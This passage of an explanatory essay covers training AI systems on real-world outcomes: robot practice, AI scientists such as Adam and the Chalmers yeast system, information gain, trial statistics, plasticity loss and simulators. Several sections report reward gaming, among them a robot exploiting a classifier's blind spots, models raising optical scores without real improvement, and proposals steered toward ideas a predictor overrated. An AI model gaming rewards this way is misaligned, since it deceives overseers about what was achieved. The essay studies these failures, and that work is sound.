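A chess program can start a new game instantly, but after a robot has packed a phone, someone has to unpack it. In the Ethernet experiment, collecting the first 5 minutes of data on the critical phase took about 40 minutes. For some tasks, robots could share the work, with one unpacking what another had packed. Amin and colleagues suggest that a higher-level policy could work out how to reset the scene. This is less promising for espresso, because making it uses up the beans.

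Hardware faults also cause delays. During the 96-robot run, a fault stopped one of the robots every 22 minutes on average. Most faults were temporary, such as a lost network connection, a low battery or a joint that had reached its limit. One robot, for example, lost contact with a sensor in its base and was collecting data again within 13 minutes. Because the other robots kept working, faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. If each fault had forced a five-minute restart of the entire fleet, the fleet would have lost nearly a fifth of its time.

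For a single robot, that rate is about one fault every 35 hours, which seems manageable. But a one-day run can't show how motors, cables and grippers hold up over months of practice. Wear also changes how a robot responds to commands, so a policy that worked in January may be slightly wrong by June. The tests on unfamiliar robots are mildly reassuring, since those robots also differed a little from the ones that had practised.

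Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, try to reduce how much practice a robot needs in each new place. Their system leaves the network's weights fixed and gives the network a memory of its recent attempts and rewards. In simulated tests, this raised average success on unfamiliar tasks from 53.3% to 60.6%. Others would move most of the practice off physical robots. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, for example, Vedder expects reinforcement learning in simulation to take over.

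Labelling takes little work by comparison, since a person only has to record one success or failure every few minutes, but the work grows with the number of robots. For some tasks, a sensor could record the outcome instead. An Ethernet port can detect a working connection, and a charger draws current only when it is plugged in properly. A neatly folded shirt produces no such signal, so the obvious substitute is a model that classifies camera images as successes or failures.

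Such a model would have to learn from human labels at first, and a robot that practised against it for thousands of attempts would find its weaknesses. If the cameras can't see the underside of a shirt, the robot could get a perfect score for a fold that leaves creases there. People looking at the same images would make the same mistake, but someone who picked up the shirt would notice. A developer could therefore have people inspect a random sample of finished shirts by hand and correct the model where its scores differ from their judgments.

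## Experiments as a source of training feedback

A robot that plugs in a cable has succeeded if the cable goes in, whereas the purpose of an experiment is to find out which of several explanations is right. A well-designed drug trial can do that equally well whether the drug works or fails, so an AI system that learns from experiments has to treat negative results as valuable too.

### Adam and Eve

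A scientist who wants to explain some observations thinks of several hypotheses and works out what each one predicts. The scientist then finds and runs an experiment on which the predictions differ, and becomes more confident in some hypotheses and less in others. The result often suggests a new hypothesis, and the process repeats.

Adam, a laboratory robot for studying baker's yeast, was the first machine to discover something new by running this loop, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). King led the project in the 2000s. Biochemists knew that yeast carried out certain reactions, but not which genes made the enzymes responsible. Adam's software proposed likely genes using a logical model of yeast metabolism. If a gene makes an enzyme that the cell needs to produce some nutrient, a strain without that gene should grow differently when the nutrient is added. Adam's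 robots grew and measured these strains, and the software revised the probability of each hypothesis.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The results supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. For six others, the scientific literature already contained strong evidence that was missing from Adam's database.

King's next robot, Eve, screened chemical compounds as possible drugs and used the results of each batch to choose the next one. King calls Eve the ancestor of the self-driving laboratory, which chooses, runs and analyses experiments within one defined area, usually to optimise something. King reserves the term "AI scientist" for systems that also form and revise hypotheses.

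### Expected information gain

A laboratory that can afford only a few experiments should choose the ones likely to teach it the most. The usual measure of this is based on entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a list of hypotheses:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each hypothesis. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain (EIG) of an experiment is the average amount by which its result should reduce the entropy:

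EIG = H(before) − Σ P(result) · H(after that result)

Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, give the example of a drug that slows down an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule that the enzyme acts on, or it may attach to another part of the enzyme. At one particular dose, the standard formulas for the two cases are:

competes: rate = S / (2 + S)

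attaches elsewhere: rate = S / (2 + 2S)

The rate is a fraction of the enzyme's top speed, and S is the amount of the molecule, scaled so that the enzyme without the drug runs at half its top speed when S is 1. When S is 0.1, the formulas give rates of 0.048 and 0.045, which would be hard to distinguish with a noisy instrument. When S is 20, they give 0.91 and 0.48.

Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit, and the instrument reports only "faster" or "slower" than the midpoint between the two predictions. With S at 20, the instrument might report the correct side 95% of the time. Either result would then make one hypothesis 95% likely and lower the entropy to 0.29 bits, an expected gain of 0.71 bits. With S at 0.1, it might report the correct side only 55% of the time. The expected gain would be 0.007 bits, and reaching the same confidence would take more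 than a hundred repeats.

This calculation covers only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose the drug destroys half the enzyme. The rate with S at 20 would again be 0.48, and the laboratory would become 95% confident that the drug attaches elsewhere. An experiment can have a high expected information gain and still increase confidence in a wrong explanation if nobody has thought of the right one.

### What happens to a result

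An experimental result can improve what an AI system does next in three ways:

- A person reads it and decides what to do.
- The model sees it in its prompt, so it affects the model's next answers but leaves the model itself unchanged.
- Training uses it to change the model's weights, so it can affect how the model handles other problems too.

Only the last of the three is training on outcomes, but the others are easy to mistake for it because in each case the next hypothesis may be better than the previous one. Adam had no prompt and no neural network. It was closest to a model that sees results in its prompt, since results changed its beliefs about particular genes but not how it reasoned. Eve did change a model's weights, in a modest way, by refitting a statistical model of which compounds were worth testing.

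In medicine, people still read most of the experimental results. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) describes two systems, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, in which teams of AI agents search the literature and propose hypotheses. Tests on cells supported some of the drugs they suggested for leukaemia and eye disease, and showed people which suggestions deserved more work. When the agents analyse laboratory data themselves, they receive the results in their prompts. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, call the full loop from hypothesis to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

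### Which feedback helps the next hypothesis

If a model is going to see results in its prompt, somebody has to decide how to present them. Yuh and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a system that divides up the work. Claude Opus 5.5 proposes formulas that might describe the data. A separate program fits the constants in each formula, calculates how well the data support it, and picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain about both the formula and its constants:

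EIG = I(Y; M) + I(Y; Θ | M)

Y is the result, M is the formula and Θ is its constants. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

The language model then receives two kinds of feedback. One is a summary of beliefs, such as how probable each formula now is. The other is the residuals, the differences between a formula's predictions and the measurements. If the true curve rises and then levels off, a straight line fitted to it will be too high at both ends and too low in the middle. This pattern in the residuals is evidence for a curve, which the model can then propose.

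Yuh and colleagues used simulated enzyme reactions and simulated forces to compare versions with both kinds of feedback, only one kind, or neither. In both settings, predictions were most accurate with both kinds and least accurate with neither. Each kind alone generally helped, but which one helped more depended on the setting.

The language model contributed mainly by thinking of formulas. In a separate test on fixed data, having the model choose a formula and constants cut the prediction error by 39%, compared with having it predict the results directly. When the program did the choosing and fitting instead, the error was 79% lower. However, the researchers had put the right formula on the list for this test. In a real investigation, the right formula may be missing from the list, and the program can't find it by fitting the others.

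A performance score alone can be misleading. In *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four language models adjusted simulated optical instruments, for example to shape a beam of light. When the models saw only a performance score, between 23.6% and 39.0% of their decisions, depending on the task, raised the score without any physical improvement. When they also saw residuals, such as how much light fell outside the intended area, this happened in 0.9% to 1.9% of decisions. The models weren't being trained, but using the score alone as a reward would have given them credit for improvements that hadn't happened.

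*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that uses a real robot arm to mix solutions to a target acidity. After each run, the system records advice for similar situations, such as starting with about 8 grams of acid if the pH is 7.74, and it adds the relevant advice to its prompt next time. This cut the time needed to reach the target acidity by 48.2% without changing the model's weights.

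### The Chalmers yeast system

King also worked on a much more ambitious system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, described in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026). Software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and linked them to measurements of amino acids inside cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that cells containing more lysine cope worse with very sugary surroundings.

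A language model designed the experiments and helped turn them into instructions for robots. The robots grew yeast with and without a chemical stressor and an added nutrient, and a mass spectrometer measured the substances inside the cells. People prepared solutions, moved some plates and files by hand, and checked the plans for safety.

Brunnsåker and colleagues assessed nine hypotheses. The effect on the yeast's resistance was in the predicted direction for three and in the opposite direction for three, and the other three showed no clear effect. Extra arginine made caffeine more harmful, as predicted, but extra lysine protected the yeast from sugar when it was predicted to make the sugar more harmful. The system had generally picked its highest-weighted hypotheses, so the other 1,900 or so may well do no better.

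Still, one failure led to a success. Glutamate was supposed to make formic acid more harmful, but it didn't. A regression on that experiment's measurements suggested that another substance, aminoadipate, was associated with resistance. The system tested aminoadipate and found that it partly protected the yeast. The ninth hypothesis needed no new experiment because the system's database already contained suitable results, which didn't support it.

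The results changed the database and the regression but not the language model's weights. They reached the language model only through its prompt, as the next hypothesis to test. If the team started a similar project on bacteria, the language model would be no better at designing experiments than before.

### Openhagen Worlds

Results in a prompt are also useful only while they stay there. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) presents a set of simulated investigations. In one, a single sample out of 32 is contaminated, and the agent can test any mixture of samples. Testing a mixture of 16 yields 1 bit of information, whereas testing one sample alone yields 0.2 bits on average, so an agent that halves the list each time needs only five tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 96% of a harder version with five successive rounds. It solved only 6% when there were eight rounds and older results dropped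 out of the prompt, even though it had a notebook.

Lorup also trained a model with 9 billion parameters on simulated laboratory work. In the replication tasks, a laboratory claims that a treatment has an effect. The model analyses the laboratory's data, designs and runs a new experiment within a budget, and decides whether to retain, revise or reject the claim, or to call the evidence insufficient. A common mistake is to treat measurements as independent when they aren't. If a laboratory gives a drug to four cages of five mice, it has treated four independent units, not 20, because mice in the same cage share food and infections.

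A program gave a reward of 1 if the agent's decisions followed the laboratory's stated rules and rested on a correct analysis, and 0 otherwise. Training used 384 tasks with eight attempts at each, and compared every attempt with the average for its task. Another run replaced a third of these tasks with method comparisons, in which the agent decides whether a new instrument for analysing patients' samples can replace an established one. Lorup tested the models on tasks that neither run had used:

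| Model | Replication | Method comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.1% | 14.1% |
| Trained on replication | 72.1% | 12.5% |
| Trained on both | 58.3% | 32.8% |

The gain on replication is large, but it didn't carry over to method comparison, which also involves choosing samples, excluding bad data and drawing a conclusion. The test had only eight method-comparison tasks, so a small change in either direction is possible. No run was repeated, so it's also hard to say whether training on both kinds of task really lowers performance on replication.

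On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, the replication-trained model's score rose from 50.1% to 60.5%, mostly because it finished more answers in the required format. On questions that it and the untrained model both answered, their accuracy was nearly the same. It solved four of the seven problems that used real data, down from six before training. Seven problems are too few to show that it got worse, but these results give no evidence that it became better at science in general.

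In a separate experiment, Lorup trained the 9-billion-parameter model mostly on its own successful attempts at the simulated investigations. One task asked for the joint effect of several causes, which the model could measure by intervening. Before training, the model answered from passive observations alone in 5 of 23 attempts. After training, it did so in 19 of 24, while its overall success rate on the task hardly changed. Estimates from passive observations were sometimes close enough to the truth to count as correct, so rewarding correct answers probably taught the model to skip the experiment. Forecasting models have the same weakness, since a forecast based on a correlation can earn the same reward as one based on a cause.

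Lorup suggests training only on attempts that include the necessary experiment. Another option is to reward the choice of experiment directly. Lorup cites a 2026 study in which Kriz and colleagues trained a model with an information-gain reward. This would discourage the shortcut, but expected information gain is calculated before the experiment, from whatever hypotheses are on the list, so in Silver and Sutton's terms it is closer to a prejudgement than to a grounded reward.

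### Periodic Labs

Lorup's program could check every answer because the simulated worlds had a hidden truth. Periodic Labs wants its reward to come from physical experiments instead. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company says its autonomous laboratories will provide gigabytes of data from each experiment, including negative results, which scientists seldom publish. One of its goals is to find better superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance.

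a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by the firm that led its funding round, describes robots that mix powders and heat them to make superconductors, magnets and heat shields. Models would read the literature, run simulations, choose what to make and learn from the result. The investors' phrase for this is that "nature becomes the reinforcement learning environment", which would mean that results change the model's weights.

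The lack of published negative results is a good reason to build a laboratory. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* points out that a model trained on published recipes learns from successes but not from the failures that would show where the limits are. Suppose chemists heat a mixture to 900°C a hundred times, it works five times, and they publish only the successes. A model trained on their papers could easily predict that 900°C works reliably. A laboratory that records every attempt would correct this, and its records would help even if they were only included in the model's prompt.

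These accounts describe a plan, and one comes from the company and another from an investor. Useful evidence would compare the same model before and after training on the laboratory's results, using materials outside the training set. Lorup's experiment is a reason to include a different kind of material in that test, because a model that has learned to make better magnets may be no better at making heat shields.

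### The objection from the history of science

An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast argues that science is a poor fit for automatic rewards, because its most important ideas can take centuries to confirm. The ancient Greek astronomer Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun. If so, nearby stars should appear to shift against more distant ones over the year, an effect called parallax. Nobody could see any shift, which counted against the theory. Friedrich Bessel first measured stellar parallax in 1838. The star he chose shifts by about a third of an arcsecond to either side, roughly the width of a small coin seen from 13 km away.

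Aristarchus's theory was right, but the prediction of a visible shift also relied on the assumption that the stars were fairly close. Philosophers of science call this an auxiliary assumption. When a prediction fails, logic shows only that the theory and its auxiliary assumptions can't all be true:

if (theory and assumption) → prediction, then no prediction → not (theory and assumption)

Probabilities don't remove the problem. Suppose an ancient astronomer thinks there is a 50% chance that the earth moves, and a 90% chance that the stars are close enough for its movement to cause a visible shift. If the earth stands still, there will be no shift at any distance. After looking and seeing none, the astronomer should lower the chance that the earth moves to:

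0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%

An astronomer who gave a 10% chance that the stars were so close would lower the theory's probability to only 47%. The same observation nearly rules out the theory for one astronomer and barely changes the other's confidence, only because they hold different untested beliefs about how far away the stars are. If everyone shares the same untested belief, it is an inherited blind spot, and a reward based on the observation will reinforce it.

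The yeast experiments had the same problem on a smaller scale. Each hypothesis was about the amount of a substance inside the cells, and the experiment assumed that feeding the cells more of it would raise that amount. In three experiments, this didn't clearly happen. In one of those three, glutamate still made yeast more sensitive to a compound called spermine, as predicted. Training that rewards correct predictions would have rewarded this one, even though the explanation behind it had probably failed.

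In astronomy, the same strategy succeeded once and then failed. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had said it would be. When Mercury's orbit also looked wrong, astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. It didn't exist, and the correct response was to replace Newton's theory with Einstein's. An AI system rewarded for discovering Neptune would have learned to respond to the problem with Mercury's orbit by looking for another planet.

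Rewarding accuracy wouldn't have helped either. The essay points out that when Copernicus published his sun-centred theory in 1543, its predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's earth-centred theory. Copernicus's theory did imply that Venus should have phases like the moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's rival theory, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth, also implied these phases. Looking at Venus therefore had zero expected information gain for choosing between the two theories.

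The essay concludes that developers can't easily train AI to make big conceptual breakthroughs this way. It attributes much of scientists' progress before 1838 to judgement that nobody can state precisely. This is a convincing objection to rewarding a theory for its next prediction. It also somewhat supports pretraining on human text, since a model may learn part of that judgement from what scientists wrote. But most research doesn't aim to replace an astronomical theory, and the essay's cases are famous partly because they took so long.

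### Questions that settle quickly

Someone who needs a stronger alloy can test a candidate by pulling a bar of it until it breaks. Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* reports that Periodic Labs is starting with the physical sciences because experiments there are relatively fast and verifiable. When a bar breaks too soon, a model can be trained on the measured strength without anyone identifying the faulty assumption. Over many attempts, training can favour the choices that tend to produce strong bars, much as robots learned to insert plugs without a theory of friction.

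King adds that nature is honest, meaning it doesn't try to deceive the scientist. This gives experiments an advantage over rewards based on people's reactions, because a chatbot can raise its sales by misleading customers, but a persuasive description of an alloy won't keep the alloy from breaking.

Experiments give less certain feedback than some supporters suggest. According to a16z, when you predict a material's properties and then make it, you know definitively whether you were right. That is roughly true of the strength of a finished bar, but less true of whether a laboratory has made a new material at all. In 2023, the A-Lab, an automated laboratory that uses its results to choose its next attempts, reported making dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that the paper needed a correction after outside researchers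 questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Training a model on the original results would have rewarded it for the disputed materials as well as the sound ones.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes, which at least show that a result is possible. If a robot heats a mixture and gets the wrong material, the intended material may be impossible to make, or the furnace may have been too cool or the powder damp. Laboratories can narrow down the cause by measuring intermediate steps, as the Chalmers team did when it checked whether the added nutrients had built up inside the cells. This only works for assumptions that someone has thought of and has an instrument to test. Astronomers before Bessel, for example, knew that the distance to the stars mattered but could not measure it.

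## Slow, costly and noisy outcomes, and what simulation can replace

Even with the right instrument, a single result is weak evidence because luck affects most outcomes. A robot with the same policy may plug in a cable on one attempt and drop it on the next. Training on outcomes therefore requires many of them, and each one often involves waiting, spending money or taking risks.

### How many trials a small improvement needs

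Say a robot succeeds half the time and a new version succeeds 55% of the time. To detect the difference, a developer needs roughly this many trials of each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For 50% and 55%, n is about 1,560. At five minutes a trial, testing both versions takes about 260 robot-hours. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% takes only about 90 trials of each version, or 15 hours in all.

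Robotics papers rarely run that many trials. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared several systems on a low-cost robot arm. A language model that handed grasping to a VLA completed 29 of 45 real tasks, and the VLA alone completed 24. If the two were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. At these success rates, confirming the difference would take about 300 trials of each system, or about 210 if both attempted the same tasks, as they did here.

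Training doesn't require a significance test, but the same noise affects it. After 50 trials of each version of the robot, the one with the 50% success rate will match or beat the better one about a third of the time. In those cases, training on the results would favour the worse version or neither.

### Delay and long sequences of actions

If a robot takes 100 actions and then fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which action caused it. The simplest policy-gradient methods make all 100 less likely. Over many attempts, good actions turn up more often in successes, but random variation in the other 99 actions makes the effect of each one hard to detect.

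The size of this problem is easy to estimate if each action adds an independent random amount to the return, with standard deviation σ. With T actions, the variance of the return is Tσ². To detect that one choice raises the return by δ compared with another, a developer needs about this many attempts with each:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · Tσ² / δ²

When δ equals σ, n is about 16 for a task with one action and nearly 1,600 for one with 100 actions. Each attempt also takes 100 times as long, so the total time is 10,000 times as long.

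A value function, like the one in the shirt-folding experiments, reduces the effect of luck in the later steps. But it has to learn from final results, and until its predictions are accurate, it will credit the wrong actions.

Delay is also a problem because learning happens in rounds. A developer can run a thousand trials at once, but can't use them to improve the next round until the results arrive. Fifty rounds take about four hours if each outcome takes five minutes, and 25 years if each takes six months. By the time results arrive, the system may no longer take the actions that produced them. Forecasting projects can limit the delay by choosing questions that resolve the next day, but doctors also have to treat diseases whose outcomes take longer.

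### What would have happened anyway

An outcome reward can reinforce an action that had nothing to do with the outcome. If 90% of patients with some mild infection recover within ten days and a medical AI prescribes a useless drug, 90% of its prescriptions will still earn the reward. What the developer needs to know is the drug's average effect:

effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the drug, and Y(0) is the same patient's outcome without it. Nobody can observe both.

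This is much less of a problem in mathematics, where a model can attempt the same question 16 times and training can compare the attempts. A doctor can't go back and try a different drug on the same patient, so the learner has to compare different patients, and something about them may have influenced both the treatment and the result. This problem, called confounding, also made the bankruptcy forecasts misleading as advice.

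A learner that chooses treatments can avoid confounding by assigning them at random. With enough patients, the groups given each treatment will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. Records of doctors' decisions can be confounded. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked frail but didn't record this, the drug will appear less effective than it is.

Records also show only the results of the actions people took. To estimate how a new policy would have done, researchers can weight each record by how much more often the new policy would have taken the same action:

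estimated value = average of r · π(a | s) / b(a | s)

Here π is the new policy, b is the one that produced the records, and r is the reward. Suppose a hospital chose drug B at random for 50 of 1,000 patients, and the new policy would always choose it. Each of those 50 patients is counted 20 times, and the other 950 are not counted. If 30 of the 50 recovered, the estimated recovery rate under the new policy is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If all 1,000 had taken drug B, the margin would have been about 3 points. The records can't be used to estimate the recovery rate for a drug that nobody prescribed.

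### Harm during exploration

Choosing at random means sometimes choosing the worse option. Suppose the standard treatment works 55% of the time and a new one works 50% of the time, and a trial that establishes this gives the new one to 1,560 patients. About 78 more of those patients will fail to recover than if they had received the standard treatment. A learner can reduce the harm by assigning more patients to whichever treatment is doing better, but it then collects less evidence about the other.

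Estimating the probability of rare accidents takes far more trials. After n attempts without an accident, the 95% upper limit on the probability of an accident is about 3/n. To show that a robot injures someone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts without an injury, or 2,500 robot-hours at five minutes each. If the robot is still learning, its policy will have changed long before it finishes those attempts. Average success rates can also hide dangerous behaviour. *RoboDojo* (2026), a comparison of general-purpose robot policies, reports that real trials revealed jerky and unsafe movements that success rates and simulation scores didn't fully capture.

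### Networks that stop learning

The world can change before the learner has worked out what to do. One robot working day and night needs nearly 11 days to complete 260 hours. If a warehouse changes its packaging every week, the comparison will mix results from different kinds of box. Giving recent results more weight helps, but it makes the estimates noisier because they effectively average fewer results.

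Years of adaptation can also damage the network. The better-known risk is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills. After long training, a network can also become worse at learning anything new, which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, the *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote.

Researchers paired 1,000 categories of photographs to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. An ordinary neural network reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. Although the tasks didn't get harder, by the 2,000th it did little better than a simple linear model, and with some settings it did worse.

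A simulated ant-like robot had a similar problem. It learned to walk with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers also use for preference training. When the researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, the robot adapted less and less well. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, it was failing every episode, and most of its network's units had become inactive.

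Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Oak Lab plans to build on, chooses which units to replace by keeping a running score of how much each one contributes:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the w's are its outgoing weights. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't immediately disturb the network's output. Because the new unit's score starts at zero, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

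On the photograph tasks, continual backpropagation preserved the network's ability to learn and outperformed the other remedies. In another test, a network learned 100 categories, five at a time. With ordinary training, it ended up 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation eliminated this loss. Continual backpropagation also kept the ant improving for 50 million steps, but the researchers had to add a mild penalty on large weights because the results were otherwise too sensitive to the settings. On the photograph tasks, such a penalty alone preserved learning over at least 5,000 tasks, without replacing any units.

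These results don't show that the method cures forgetting. In the 100-category test, the network kept training on the old categories because Dohare and colleagues wanted to study learning ability separately from memory. The results therefore don't establish Sutton's claim, made on Sequoia Capital's podcast, that forgetting is "totally curable" with related ideas.

Language models can lose plasticity too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in repeated cycles. After each cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The two smallest models began to get worse right after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters began to get worse after the seventh cycle, or 280 billion tokens. The decline started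 later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Mixing the languages throughout training didn't prevent the decline. It isn't clear how much this matters for models thousands of times larger, which may finish training before the effect appears.

### Practising in a varied simulator

A simulator removes several of these obstacles. It can run thousands of attempts in parallel without injuring anyone, and it doesn't need a person to reset the scene. It can also return to exactly the same starting point and try a different action. However, the policy may learn something that is true only in the simulator.

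The usual precaution is domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's uncertain properties for each attempt. The training goal becomes:

choose π to maximise E[G(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn at random

Here G is the return, and ξ stands for properties such as mass, friction, lighting and camera position. If friction is always 0.5 in the simulator, the robot that has to lift a 200-gram orange can learn to press with about 2 newtons, and it will then drop a wet orange whose friction is 0.25. If friction varies between 0.25 and 0.5 during training, the robot can learn to press with 4 newtons every time, or to start gently and tighten its grip if the orange slips. Randomisation helps only if the designer thinks of the right properties and chooses ranges that include their real values.

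In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) combined randomisation with measurement. They rebuilt a tabletop scene in a simulator from one successful real demonstration. A language model then wrote a program to control the robot, ran it in the simulator and revised it after failures. On new layouts, the revised programs succeeded in 97% of simulated attempts, compared with 27% for programs written without practice in the simulator.

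Before practice began, the researchers checked the simulator by replaying the real robot's recorded movements in it. If the simulated gripper missed an apple that the real one had picked up, something in the simulated scene was wrong. They also compared the outlines of simulated objects with the camera images. These checks matter because success on several tasks fell to zero when the researchers deliberately made objects 10% too large or small, or the table 2 centimetres too low. But mass and friction hardly affected either check, so the researchers randomised them. In the real world, the finished programs for this robot and three others succeeded in 80% of 280 trials.

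### Success in simulation and in reality

The gap between simulated and real success varies widely among systems tested in 2026. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report one of the smallest gaps in *SimRetract*. They trained a robot arm entirely in simulation to take over a retractor (the instrument that holds a surgical wound open) from a surgeon's hand, then tested it with surgeons on a model abdomen. Hickok's five systems had also trained without real data from the test robot, and each attempted the same 45 layouts in simulation and in reality.

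| System | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical arm, grasping the retractor (Wang and colleagues) | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 (Hickok) | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5, a VLA (Hickok) | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7, a VLA (Hickok) | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5, a VLA (Hickok) | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2, a VLA (Hickok) | 24% | 16% |

All five systems scored higher in Hickok's simulator than in reality, but their ranking was the same in both, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Part of the gap in scores arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robots tended to knock it out of place.

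Other simulators rank policies less reliably. *RoboDojo* found only partial agreement between simulated and real rankings, although its simulated and real tasks weren't matched one to one. Its best policy completed 12.8% of attempts at 18 real tasks, while people operating the robots remotely completed all of them. A high simulated score can also come from memorising the simulator's scenes. Kadam and Parsa describe two vision-language-action models that scored above 90% on a popular simulated benchmark and 0% after researchers moved the objects slightly.

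Simulation can also be too pessimistic. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy trained only on real data succeeded in 70% of real attempts to put glasses on a wooden shelf, but in none of the simulated ones. The correlation between its simulated and real success rates was 0.96 across general tasks, but adding three tasks that needed precision lowered it to 0.74. Scoring can differ too. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on matching tasks in both settings. People judged by eye whether real objects were aligned well enough, while a program applied a fixed tolerance in simulation. In one simulated attempt, the model kept adjusting the alignment until it ran out of steps.

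Even a small gap between simulated and real success rates can hide serious errors in a simulator. The surgical robot used a mask that blacked out everything in its camera images except the retractor. With the mask, it succeeded in 94% of attempts in simulation and 90% on the real robot. When Wang and colleagues removed the mask, success fell to 88% in simulation, a difference of three attempts in 50, but to 22% on the real robot. A developer who relied on the simulator would have had little reason to keep the mask.

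The simulator also had no soft tissue, so it couldn't test whether the robot kept the wound open as the surgeon had left it. An attempt counted as a success if the retractor didn't drop. In the real trials, the robot grasped the retractor 90% of the time but preserved the opening only 78% of the time. A version trained without examples of recovering from small errors grasped the retractor in 80% of simulated trials and 78% of real ones, but preserved the opening in only 34% of the real trials.

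### Learned world models

Instead of writing a simulator by hand, developers can train one on recordings. V-JEPA 2, the Meta model mentioned earlier, predicts how a robot's movements will change an abstract representation of the scene. To plan, it receives a picture of the goal and searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to it:

choose a₁, …, a_H to minimise ‖ẑ(a₁, …, a_H) − z*‖

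Here ẑ is the predicted representation after H actions and z* is the representation of the goal picture. The search tries random actions, keeps the best, samples more like them and repeats. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. Nobody has to supply a reward or label the recordings as successes or failures.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports robot tests in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. The robots grasped a cup 65% of the time and a box 25%. They moved a cup to a new place 80% of the time and a box 65%, but for these longer tasks the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages. Planning further ahead is difficult because errors accumulate from one prediction to the next and the number of possible plans grows quickly. With ten possible movements at each step, there are ten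 billion sequences of ten steps.

Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2, RoboJEPA, has up to 8 billion parameters and learned from 12 types of robot. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) gave the model only a picture of the final goal. The largest version grasped objects in 67% of real-world attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them correctly in 27%. The last figure isn't directly comparable with V-JEPA 2's results because RoboJEPA, unlike V-JEPA 2, had no pictures of intermediate steps.

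Larger models generally planned better, and models with lower prediction errors on unfamiliar recordings did better at simulated planning tasks. Developers can therefore use prediction error to compare world models before testing them on a robot. However, the models couldn't push an object successfully in simulation until training used about 10²² operations. Training them on ten steps of their own predictions instead of two also helped with tasks that required planning further ahead, because they learned to cope with earlier errors. Zholus and colleagues estimate that RoboJEPA is close to the lowest prediction error it can reach with its present data and methods.

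A learned model can capture physics that an engineer would have left out, but only if the recordings show it. Hickok cites research in which world models often predicted success for attempts that had failed. This is especially harmful in planning, because a search for the best prediction tends to find the largest overestimates. If 800 actions are equally good and the predictions contain independent random errors, the top-rated action will be overrated by about three standard deviations of the error on average.

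### Predicting experiments instead of running them

The same approach can reduce the number of experiments that an AI scientist needs. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose better ways of training other language models. Testing one proposal on a model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 GPU-hours. They calculate that a typical reinforcement-learning run would need 25,600 such tests, or about 1.15 million GPU-hours, which would cost more than $16 million.

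The researchers used predictions as the reward instead. A second language model, GPT-6 Sol, read the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt and estimated how much each new proposal would help. Early in training, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. But when the 100 results stayed fixed, its accuracy fell to 37% by the end, which is worse than guessing, because training had steered the proposals towards ideas that the predictor overrated.

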